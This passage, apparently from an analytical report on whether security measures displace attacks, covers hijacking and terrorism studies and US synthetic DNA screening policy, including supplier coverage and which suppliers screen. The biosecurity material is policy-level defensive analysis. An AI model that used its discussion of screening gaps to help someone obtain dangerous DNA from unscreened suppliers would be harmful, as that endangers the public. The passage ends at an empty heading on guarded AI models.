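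Lum and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and describe their pooling as exploratory and illustrative. The five studies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Enders and Sandler helped write three of them and four used versions of the same chronology of terrorist attacks. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluated programmes, rates airport screening "promising" for reducing hijackings but cautions that such old results may not apply to airports today.

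An even more important problem is that the pooled counts don't include how much harm each type of attack did to its victims, so an analyst can't tell from them whether metal detectors reduced total harm. A hijacking in which nobody is hurt counts the same as an assassination, and the four hijackings of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, would count as four events. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so replacing each hijacking with one kidnapping could have increased the harm. But a hijacking may endanger hundreds of passengers, and a kidnapping only one person.

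### Who the hijackers were

Many hijackers in these years were not terrorists in the usual sense. Some wanted a ransom, and many wanted to go to Cuba. Dugan and colleagues analysed 826 attempts between 1947 and 1985, of which 272 involved a diversion to Cuba and only 123 came with political, religious or social demands. Someone who hijacks a plane to reach Cuba can't get there by kidnapping a diplomat. The fall in hijackings and the rise in kidnappings may therefore have involved mostly different people, in which case the rise was a coincidence or had another cause.

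Dugan and colleagues examined how long it took until the next attempt and whether the gap grew after February 1973. Converted to percentages, their estimates for the metal detectors and the two measures that followed within a month are:

| Hijackings | Change in the rate of attempts | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from American airports | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| Flights from elsewhere | −48% | −65% to −22% |
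| Non-terrorist | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues' best estimate is that terrorist hijacking attempts fell by nearly half, but there were so few attempts that the confidence interval is wide and the fall wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. When they compared terrorists with other hijackers directly, the difference was well within what chance could produce, and they describe it as only weak support for the idea that terrorists respond less to such measures.

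Terrorists may have seemed harder to deter than other hijackers mainly because they boarded at less protected airports, not because of their motives. Only five of the terrorist hijackings in the data began in the United States, where the measures came first and were probably strongest. The estimate for terrorists is almost identical to the one for all flights from outside the United States. Dugan and colleagues also tried later starting dates and still found no significant effect on terrorists, but other countries introduced metal detectors gradually and at different times, so no single date would suit every country.

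They also found that attempts came faster after several successful hijackings close together. A defence that prevents successes may therefore prevent imitations too, which would be a form of diffusion. But this pattern appeared only among non-terrorist hijackings.

Criminologists have also objected to Enders and Sandler's conclusion. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) repeats several criticisms that Clarke and Graeme Newman made ten years earlier. It argues that different kinds of attack require different skills and resources and serve different purposes, and that terrorist groups around the world don't act as one organisation that moves its efforts from hijacking to assassination. It adds that there was no sign of a shift from hijacking airliners to bombing them. These are reasonable objections to treating a worldwide total as the choices of a single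 attacker, but they don't rule out displacement within a group that already knew how to carry out both kinds of attack. The absence of extra bombings is also weak evidence about kidnapping, which was the closer substitute for hijackers who wanted to bargain.

A better test is to follow only the groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced, since the detectors could have blocked only them. Criminologists did this with the Global Terrorism Database, an open record of attacks since 1970. They found that some alternative kinds of attack increased (displacement) while others decreased (diffusion), depending on the method, the type of target and the weapon. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025) cites that work as evidence that terrorists, like other offenders, sometimes change their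 targets and weapons. These mixed results don't support a general rule that committed groups always switch, or one that they rarely do.

Hijacking also returned to some extent, with 20 attempts from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler attribute the revival to hijackers who had found ways around the screening. Many were again trying to reach Cuba. Perry and colleagues would call this adaptation rather than displacement, because the weakness was found by later offenders and not by those the screening had originally stopped. A low rate of displacement in the first few years may therefore not last.

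### American targets after 2001

The attacks of September 11 led to a much larger increase in security. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether protecting targets inside the United States had moved attacks to American targets abroad, such as embassies and businesses. They used the same type of model as Enders and Sandler, with data from 1994 to 2013 split into one series for attacks inside the country and another for attacks on American targets elsewhere. If attackers had moved abroad, the first series should have fallen and the second risen, but both fell significantly.

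Hsu and colleagues explain this by terrorist groups' abilities and main aims. Attacking a distant country is difficult, and only a handful of anti-American groups had ever operated outside their own countries. Most were fighting local conflicts, mainly against other enemies. Better security in American cities didn't interrupt their usual activities, so they had no blocked attacks to replace. On this view, the number of people who share an ideology is a poor guide to how many of them a defence will displace.

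That explanation is plausible, but the test of displacement is too weak to reject it as convincingly as Hsu and colleagues claim. September 2001 marks the start of many policies at once, including wars, arrests, intelligence work and stronger protection for American sites abroad. A proper buffer area has no new defences, but American targets overseas did. Attacks there could have fallen because of those defences even if some attackers had moved from the United States.

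The study also counted only American targets, and a group that found them too difficult could have attacked another country instead. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) used a mathematical model of terrorist networks to predict that most other members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, would see sharp increases in attacks if the United States deterred attacks on itself without reducing the total supply of terrorism. This prediction depends on the assumption that groups will keep attacking somebody, but it is consistent with the finding that American targets became safer at home and abroad.

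Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that from 1970 to 2000 there were just over three domestic terrorist attacks worldwide for every transnational one, and from 2005 to 2020 more than twelve. Stronger borders may have kept some attackers at home. But civil wars could also have raised the ratio by producing more domestic terrorism, so the ratio doesn't measure how many attackers gave up on foreign targets.

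Another difficulty is that the counts come from the Global Terrorism Database, which includes only attacks that somebody began to carry out. If attackers moved to a new target and the police arrested them during planning, the database would omit the plot, and estimates based on it would understate how often blocked attackers try again.

### The West Bank barrier

Israel began building a barrier between its population centres and the West Bank in the middle of 2002, during a wave of suicide bombings. According to the Israel Security Agency, attackers from the Palestinian territories carried out 5,180 attacks in 2001 and 2002 and killed 603 people. The barrier is politically and legally contentious, partly because some of it stands on occupied land. Perry and colleagues set that controversy aside and studied the barrier's effect on attacks between 1999 and 2011.

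Most terrorism studies examine a change that happened on a single date, but the barrier was built in six segments over several years. Nearly 500 of the planned 560 kilometres were in operation by the end of 2009. Perry and colleagues could therefore check whether attackers shifted to entering Israel where the barrier was unfinished, or to attacking Israeli settlements on the Palestinian side.

Perry and colleagues found that suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths all fell, with little if any displacement. In some places attackers switched to more opportunistic attacks that needed less planning, but these were probably less deadly than the bombings that prompted the barrier. Attacks and deaths on the Palestinian side also fell, by considerably more than the researchers expected from earlier studies of diffusion, the spread of a measure's benefits beyond the places it protects.

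They conclude that the barrier, not outside events, probably caused these changes. This contradicts two prominent writers on suicide terrorism, Robert Pape and Mia Bloom. Pape argues that groups use suicide attacks because the attacks force foreign powers to withdraw, and that the remedy is to end occupations. Bloom argues that reducing Palestinians' motivation for such attacks matters more than reducing their ability to carry them out. If Pape and Bloom are right, blocking one route should have sent attackers to another.

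The barrier probably didn't cause the whole decline in attacks. Construction began near the peak of the violence, in the area with the most serious attacks, so some decline was likely anyway. Israeli forces had also re-entered the main West Bank cities a few months earlier. Perry and colleagues use "the barrier" to mean the fence together with patrols, checkpoints and military activity on both sides of it. Raids that arrest attackers would affect displacement very differently from a fence that keeps them out, because people in prison can't look for another route.

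The large fall in attacks on the Palestinian side is also ambiguous. Perry and colleagues treat it as diffusion, helped by the operations that the barrier made possible. But if attacks fell steeply even where the fence protected nobody, a common cause may have reduced them everywhere. The fence's gradual construction is the best evidence against this, because a general decline would not be expected to follow the opening of one segment after another. It is less useful for separating the effect of the fence from that of the patrols, which arrived with it. The study is fairly good evidence that the combined measures reduced attacks without moving them along the line, but much weaker evidence about what a passive obstacle would do alone.

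### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they looked for different kinds of change. Enders and Sandler found that terrorists changed methods. Hsu and colleagues and Perry and colleagues mainly checked whether attacks moved elsewhere and found little or no movement, so all three could be right. Similarly, reviews of ordinary crime found displacement more common than diffusion for every kind of change except a change of place.

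The researchers also differ in how they picture the attacker. Economists usually imagine an organisation with a budget, which spends less on hijacking when hijacking becomes expensive and has resources left for something else. Criminologists imagine people with particular skills who operate in places they know. The economists' picture better fits an established group with money, several trained teams and a list of demands, while the criminologists' better fits someone who has learned one method or is fighting over one town. A defence could push the first kind of attacker to other targets or methods but stop the second, and a worldwide count of attacks would combine these effects.

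The attackers' aims also differed. Groups in the 1970s often took hostages to bargain, and they had several ways to take them. For a group that wants to kill people in a particular country, a barrier around that country blocks many methods at once. The best way to predict whether attackers will switch methods is therefore to ask what else would have served their purpose, which is also how the analysis of ordinary theft begins.

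### Whether the remaining attacks become deadlier

A defence could reduce the number of attacks and still fail if attackers respond with more force. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) summarises a test of this by Henda Hsu and David McDowall, who studied aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001. They examined attacks that killed or injured at least one person other than an attacker, and found that those on the protected targets did not become deadlier after security improved.

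Three years later, the same two researchers and a colleague found a more worrying result for American targets abroad. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) reports that 23 percent of attacks on these targets killed someone before October 2001 and about 64 percent did afterwards. Excluding attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, the share still rose by 18 percentage points. Attacks on non-American targets, which served as the control, showed no significant change. Hsu and colleagues conclude that American measures after 2001 unintentionally made the terrorist threat abroad more lethal.

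A higher share of deadly attacks doesn't necessarily mean more of them. Suppose 23 of 100 attacks killed someone, and better security then stopped 64 of the others. The same 23 deadly attacks would make up about 64 percent of the remaining 36. With that rise in share, deadly attacks would have become less common only if total attacks fell by more than about 64 percent. The total did fall, according to the 2018 study, but whether deadly attacks became more or less common depends on how much it fell.

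Hsu and colleagues had expected something like this. They suggested that when attacks become harder, groups may carry out only the ones that promise the most effect. Careless or weakly motivated attackers may simply drop out, which would make the public safer. Or the remaining attackers may choose more destructive plans, in which case displacement would have raised the harm of each attack, which is *k* in the formula from the beginning. Percentages aren't enough to tell which happened, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan make it difficult to compare attacks before and after 2001.

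*Suicide attacks and hard targets* offers some evidence that attackers match their methods to the defences they face. Using records of at least 22,000 attacks in more than 150 countries between 1970 and 2016, it finds that attackers used suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets, and that these attacks were more likely to succeed there. The pattern holds for domestic and foreign military targets. It doesn't show that protecting a target causes a group to adopt suicide attacks, because the groups that attack armies may differ from those that attack markets. But it suggests that some groups will sacrifice members to attack a protected target instead of choosing an easier one.

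Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's point about kidnappings suggests that hardening could also increase deaths by pushing terrorists toward kinds of attack that are already deadlier, even if attacks on the hardened targets don't become more lethal. A study of only the protected airports and embassies can't detect this. Evaluators would have to record deaths across every plausible alternative.

### Aum Shinrikyo

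The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a rare example of a group that shifted its emphasis from one weapon of mass harm to another. Published histories agree that it began trying to develop biological weapons in 1990, that its attempts to use them caused no known deaths, and that it later put more effort into chemical weapons. The two programmes overlapped. The sect's members killed eight people with a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

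Aum's own failure seems to have driven the change. The group had money, property and scientifically trained members, and the histories don't describe a regulation or a supplier's refusal that ended its biological programme. Aum is therefore not an example of a defence displacing an attack, although people sometimes discuss it as one.

The case is still evidence of persistence, since the sect's leaders kept their aim through several years of failure and were willing to pursue it by a very different method. A defence that makes attempts fail might leave a similar group willing to try another method. In this case the alternative also did far more harm than the method that had failed, so the number of attackers who switch would have been a poor measure of the danger.

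One notorious case can't show how often displacement happens, though. Historians study Aum because it eventually killed people. A group that failed with its first weapon, lost interest and broke up would probably have left little record, and nobody can know how many such groups have existed. Looking only at attackers who became famous will make displacement seem more common than it is.

### A starting rate for committed attackers

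Individual plots raise the same problem, but they can at least show that switching happens. Marchment and colleagues describe Mark Domingo, who was convicted of plotting to bomb a rally in California in 2019. He had considered attacking a Jewish place of worship, but told an undercover agent that the security cameras and businesses in the area had put him off. The cameras may well have protected that building, but only his arrest ended his plans. A database of completed attacks would include neither the target he rejected nor the one he chose.

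Better reviews may eventually help. In April 2025 Marchment and colleagues published a plan for a map of research on protecting crowded places from terrorism, and stated that no such map or systematic review existed. They plan to record five forms of displacement. The Campbell Collaboration's *Campbell title registrations to date* (2024) also lists a planned review of deterrence against terrorism in OECD countries. More reviews won't solve the shortage of data, however. CREST's *Evaluation approaches for the protection of venues and public spaces from terrorism* calls the evidence on protective security shallow, and explains that when a measure is meant to ensure that nothing happens, it is very hard to prove that the measure worked.

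For now, it makes sense to widen the range for *d*, the share of blocked attackers who switch, instead of replacing it with a new average. The range for ordinary crime, after a pessimistic adjustment, was 0.25 to 0.75. For an organised group with a lasting aim, the top should probably rise to 1, because Enders and Sandler's results are compatible with other attacks completely replacing hijackings, and none of the more reassuring studies covered every alternative a group might choose. The bottom can stay at about 0.25, because many groups seem tied to a place, a conflict or a set of skills.

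Within that range, a group's existing capabilities matter more than its members' commitment to their cause. A group that already knows how to use a second method belongs near the top. One that would need to recruit new people and spend years learning probably belongs lower, because it might break up in that time. At the top of the range, a defence loses all its benefit if the alternative attack is as harmful as the blocked one.

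The number of attacks can grow even when the number of attackers doesn't. A group that gives up one hijacking might carry out three kidnappings with the same people and money. In that case *d* is still 1, and *k* should include the expected harm of all three kidnappings.

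## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone turned away by one DNA company can ask another for the same DNA, whereas a hijacker who turns to kidnapping has to learn a different crime. If the second company ships the DNA, the first company's refusal has prevented nothing, because the replacement attempt is as dangerous as the blocked one (in the formula, *k* equals *h*). The value of screening therefore depends heavily on *d*, the share of people who try elsewhere after a refusal, and on whether the next supplier stops them too.

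### What suppliers check

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA by mail order. The customer sends a sequence, the order of the DNA's chemical units (nucleotides), and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Before making the DNA, a company that screens orders uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks the customer, for instance by looking up the person's employer and publications and searching sanctions lists.

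A match doesn't prove bad intent, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also need DNA from dangerous pathogens. Somebody usually has to judge whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order before shipping, refusing or reporting it. Companies can do this themselves or hire a specialist. According to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, nearly all the specialists are American. The US health department's page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* (ASPR) summarises guidance that also asks resellers and customers to keep records and to verify anyone to whom they pass on sequences of concern.

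Checking customers costs more than checking sequences. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy written for the think tank IFP by staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit biosecurity funder, reports that free software can screen sequences but a human reviewer costs $14.04 per customer. It cites a study in which AI assistance cut this to $1.18 with equal or better accuracy. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a manual check on a new customer costs between 7 and 20 percent of the first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. When checks are manual, a company that skips them can noticeably undercut its competitors.

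### From voluntary checks to federal rules

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies started screening before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared orders with the sequences of tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. In 2002, scientists in New York State reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material, and one of them said they meant the work as a warning. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that companies screen every order and that a central clearinghouse look for related orders at other companies, so his plan accounted for customers who might go elsewhere.

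In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it sent to a house in London. Scientists had helped make the piece as harmless as possible. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended common, mandatory screening standards. It also proposed tying federal funding to the use of companies that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no regulator, and published it in 2010.

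DNA synthesis companies disagreed about how much screening they could afford. In 2009, a group of German firms was finishing a code that required experts to examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences. Critics considered it less effective, and the two companies soon withdrew it. That November, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol. Mehta and Hopkins explain that one purpose was to reduce "venue shopping", in which a customer tries several suppliers until one sells without screening.

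By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) directed agencies to make researchers with federal funding buy only from suppliers that followed its practices. Suppliers declared their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* records that the first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The 2024 framework was in doubt almost as soon as it began, so it provides little evidence on how a settled rule would work.

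### The November 2026 policy

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The rule also applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

To qualify, a supplier must send applicable orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy differs from the 2024 framework mainly in how the government checks compliance:

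| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that screening works | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST sets standards, verifies screeners and runs test attacks on screeners and suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules cover their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised |

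A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. NTI adds that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, and that the policy ties compliance to the law against defrauding the government. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in the Chinese press, reports reactions that the journal *Science* gathered from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in a short time. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding. The policy is also an executive one, so a later administration can change it without going through Congress.

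The policy's main limit is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of American human pathogen research without federal funding at about 25 percent. The policy encourages screening of all orders but can't enforce this. According to NTI, a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone but doesn't have to.

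The 25 percent figure understates how much this limit matters. The penalties fall on researchers who value their grants, and a person planning mass murder is unlikely to worry about losing one. The policy can stop such a person only indirectly, by leading suppliers to screen customers it doesn't cover, so its effect on security depends on how widely suppliers do this.

### Bills in Congress and measures abroad

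Congress could extend the requirement to everyone. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House of Representatives. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

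NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Major American manufacturers support a law that covers the whole market, partly because they now compete with firms that don't pay for screening.

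Mehta and Hopkins describe three foreign measures:

| Place | Measure | Who has to screen | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells nucleic acids in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of global annual revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
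| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

The British government has also named mandatory screening as a priority, according to IFP.

Even if all these laws pass, they will directly bind only a minority of the world's suppliers. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, of which 25 percent are in the United States, 11 percent in the European Union and 33 percent in China. American and European laws would together cover 36 percent. China had no national screening policy when Mehta and Hopkins wrote, although its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

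### The weakest-supplier objection

*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the concern in general terms. Companies compile their own lists of dangerous sequences, so a customer might approach several in the hope that one won't flag the order. Some people go further and argue that a single supplier that doesn't screen makes the screening by all the others useless.

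An attacker refused by one supplier may turn to another that doesn't screen. Criminologists' findings about ordinary offenders make this a serious objection to screening, because another supplier of the same DNA is almost a perfect substitute and someone who plans for months has a lasting motive. A defender can do little about either, but may be able to hide which suppliers screen.

Sentinel argues that the objection considers only denial, meaning catching and refusing the order. Screening can also work by deterrence, if fear of an investigation stops someone from ordering, and by monitoring, if reports and records lead the police to someone who did order. A customer who tries several companies gives each of them a chance to report the attempt. On this view, a supplier that screens helps even if the customer later finds one that doesn't.

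To estimate how much coverage this requires, they built a model in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing biological misuse for more than 25 years. The model is a Markov chain, in which a person moves between stages with set probabilities. Before ordering, the person may give up or the police may intervene. Otherwise the person chooses a supplier, and gets the DNA if that supplier doesn't screen or if its screening fails. If the screening works, the supplier may report the attempt. Someone who is neither discouraged nor arrested can try again.

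The published results depend strongly on coverage:

- Patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and going from 10 to 20 percent coverage makes little difference.
- Protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent.
- At roughly 70 to 80 percent, deterrence, denial and monitoring together reduce the risk meaningfully.

IFP therefore sets a target for 2030 of more than 80 percent of companies screening both orders and customers. It also wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. IFP says that 80 percent is not a sharp threshold and that some risk remains even at 90. It also finds that high coverage isn't enough if the screening works badly or if it is easy to tell which companies don't screen.

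The general shape is believable. A refused customer loses little more than time when few companies screen, but once most do, each further attempt gives someone another chance to raise the alarm. For the same reason, a law could achieve much more than a gradual rise in voluntary screening.

The percentages deserve less confidence. The modellers had to choose values for how many attackers screening deters and how often the police would catch one, because there are no cases from which to estimate them. IFP doesn't print these values, though Sentinel Bio provides the model on request. If the modellers assumed that deterrence grows with coverage, part of the steep improvement comes from that assumption. The published curve also covers only mail-order, gene-length DNA. It accounts for people who switch suppliers but not for those who switch to another kind of attack, so it can't show how much total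 danger falls.

If the curve is roughly right, American and European laws would not be enough by themselves. Their direct coverage of 36 percent is in the range where the model shows little benefit. Adding China would raise direct coverage to 69 percent, which is well into the range where protection improves but still below the target. The rest would have to come from other countries or from companies that screen voluntarily.

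Coverage is also hard to measure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The true share is probably higher, since some companies may screen without advertising it. The paper's count also appears to include many companies outside IFP's 200 makers of gene-length DNA. Eighty percent would be about 160 companies by IFP's count and 560 by the paper's.

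### How far the LoJack comparison holds

IFP argues that DNA screening can work with partial coverage if attackers can't tell which providers screen, just as LoJack, a hidden car tracker, can deter thieves who can't tell which cars have it.

Like a car owner who buys LoJack, a DNA company that screens orders pays for protection that mostly benefits other people. And nobody is likely to trace misused DNA back to a company that didn't screen. This is a good argument for making screening compulsory.

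The comparison with LoJack fits the coverage model much less well. LoJack seems to have worked at 2 percent coverage, but in the model 10 or 20 percent achieves almost nothing. If DNA screening worked like LoJack, the first few companies to adopt it would bring most of the benefit, and a target of 80 percent would be higher than necessary. The model is probably the better guide, because sparse hidden protection mainly catches people who offend often, and someone planning a single attack may place few orders. LoJack also sent police directly to a stolen car, which is good evidence of a crime. A flagged DNA order usually has an innocent explanation, so a report is less likely to lead to an arrest.

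Gonzalez-Navarro's study of car theft in Mexico, which IFP doesn't discuss, is a better test of what happens when offenders know where the protection is. Thefts that moved to nearby states replaced an estimated 18 percent of those prevented. The protection was still worth having even though it was visible, which counts against the strongest form of the weakest-supplier objection. But distance is a much smaller obstacle to people ordering DNA by mail than it was to Mexican car thieves, so displacement between DNA suppliers could easily be higher.

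The Mexican study also offers some support for strategic ambiguity, since most of the deterrent effect remained after many owners had let their tracking lapse with no visible sign. A national screening law might work similarly. IFP argues that once a whole country requires screening, an attacker has to assume that any company there may screen, even if some break the law. Ambiguity seems less plausible without a law, because companies that screen voluntarily often have commercial reasons to say so.

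### A public list of certified suppliers

The new policy makes it easier to tell which suppliers screen their orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, reports that the health department will work with the Department of Agriculture to keep a public list of Adherent Suppliers. Five months earlier, IFP had warned against listing the companies that screen, because a list would also point to those that might not.

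The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* already links to a list of suppliers that declared compliance with the 2024 framework. Companies have also advertised their compliance, as Eurofins Genomics does in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. The new list will be more informative because it will rest on a government standard and federally funded laboratories will have to use it.

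The government would probably have to publish the list of acceptable companies, because researchers who can lose their funding for buying from the wrong company need to see it. The government could give the list only to those researchers, but so many people would need it that it probably wouldn't stay secret.

A company's absence from the list of certified suppliers is at first only a weak sign that it doesn't screen orders. It may screen carefully but remain uncertified because it has no customers with American federal funding, or because it follows another country's rules. Absence will become a stronger sign if most companies that screen get certified, though by then there should be fewer companies that don't screen. A law covering every supplier would reduce the problem further, at least within the country that passed it.

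The Sentinel paper reports that its authors took part in one unpublished test of suppliers and reviewed two others, and that these tests confirmed that current screening is inadequate. The researchers kept the results private to avoid exposing particular weaknesses and to preserve uncertainty about who screens. Those are good reasons, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the finding or judging whether the industry has reached 80 percent. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which suppliers are certified while keeping individual test results confidential. This would reveal which suppliers have promised to screen but preserve some uncertainty about how well they do it.

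Monrad and colleagues welcomed the policy the day after its release as a big step towards their targets. They again named strategic ambiguity as one of those targets but did not discuss the list. Their targets for coverage and ambiguity now conflict, at least until Congress acts. For now, an analyst should probably give little weight to deterrence through uncertainty and judge the policy mainly on whether it catches dangerous orders and reports the people who place them.

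### Signs that screening spreads

The 2024 framework did influence companies outside the United States. Sentinel reports an interview with at least one German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American federal grants. If the supplier uses the tool for all its orders, it now also does a better job of screening customers with no connection to the United States.

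One company's account can't show how common this is, but many companies have the same incentive. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to follow American requirements to sell to these buyers, and Mehta and Hopkins think domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The second estimate fits a law covering the whole American market better than the current policy, which still lets foreign companies sell to private American buyers without certification.

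This resembles diffusion of benefits, since a rule for one group of customers may also protect against others. But criminologists use the term for a fall in offences, and the German case shows only that a defence spread to another company. It can't show that the company's new tool stopped or discouraged anybody.

The market could also split. Suppliers that want federally funded customers would pay for verified screening, while some of the others might specialise in private customers and charge less. Honest private customers might then switch to the cheaper companies, and the share of orders screened would fall even if no attacker switched. According to NTI, the policy's preamble states that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 also cites, hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. Cheaper customer checks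 make that more likely, because a company that already screens most of its orders would save little by exempting the rest.

### Other routes

Instead of switching suppliers, an attacker might stop trying to order DNA. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but describes it as one tool among many. She worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other ways of obtaining dangerous pathogens. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

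Sentinel and its research partners spent several months comparing more than 200 other places to intervene, including the sale of ordinary laboratory equipment, and found none as promising as screening DNA orders. Restrictions on a specialised material may affect only one kind of pathogen, so an attacker could choose another. But nearly all attempts to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic require synthetic DNA, so switching pathogens wouldn't usually avoid the screening.

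This is a good reason to begin with DNA, but it applies only to engineered pathogens, not to every biological attack. IFP names stores of live pathogens as a comparably important place to improve security. Switching to a different kind of attack would usually require different skills and materials, so *d* should be lower than it is for switching suppliers. The expected harm of the alternative could be lower or higher, and the coverage model doesn't estimate it.

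Screening may also become less effective over time, as airport screening did when hijackers found ways around it. Advances in biotechnology and AI have exposed technical weaknesses in current methods, which researchers are working to fix. In their November 2026 post, Monrad and colleagues admit that screening could eventually become "less robust than we previously hoped". They are optimistic about the improvements under way, but say they would give screening, which they have long championed, a lower priority if circumstances required it. Sentinel has also started a programme to secure other parts of the biological supply chain and plans to develop better ways of passing warning signs to the police.

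The admission is credible because it comes from people who have invested heavily in screening and had just won a policy they wanted. It makes a long-term forecast of screening's benefits much less certain, but it doesn't make the policy a mistake. They always presented screening partly as a way to gain time while other defences develop, and a measure that works for several years could still do that.

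### No attacks to count

No known attack has used a biological weapon made with synthetic DNA, so researchers haven't observed screening either preventing such attacks or pushing attackers to other methods. The absence of attacks can't show that voluntary screening worked, since there were none before it began either. Many suppliers infer from this record that the risk is small. That inference was reasonable in the past, but it is less reliable now that AI is making difficult biological work accessible to more people.

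The usual calculations can't measure displacement here. The weighted displacement quotient would be zero divided by zero, because the numbers of attacks in the protected area and the buffer would be zero both before and after the policy. Better buffers or ten more years of data wouldn't change that unless attacks occurred.

Economic analyses have to assume a level of risk instead. IFP cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. If that figure makes no allowance for displacement, screening would still pay for itself as long as about 29 percent of the benefit remained after displacement. If the alternatives were equally harmful, a *d* of 0.25 would leave about £2.60 in benefits for every £1 spent, while a *d* of 0.75 would leave just under 90 pence. Screening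 therefore looks worthwhile over most of the range suggested by ordinary crime, but not at the high end. These figures all depend on the assumed chance of an attack, which could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

Researchers can still measure some of what comes before an attack, including how many suppliers screen and how many test orders those suppliers catch. The new reporting system may also reveal some displacement between suppliers. If a customer refused by one supplier places a similar order with another certified supplier, federal authorities could receive both reports and connect them. Most such customers will probably be legitimate researchers with paperwork problems, but a few repeated attempts might deserve investigation. But orders to companies outside the system, where displacement is most likely, would generate no reports.

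## Hardened computer systems and guarded AI models

Payment cards are the best-measured digital case of what happens when a defence blocks one method and leaves a close substitute open. Researchers have no attacks with synthetic DNA to count, but British banks recorded 3.8 million cases of card fraud in 2025, and the industry has published its losses by method for more than twenty years. In the mid-2000s, the banks made it much harder to use a copied or stolen card in a shop but did little to protect online purchases.

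### Chip cards in Britain

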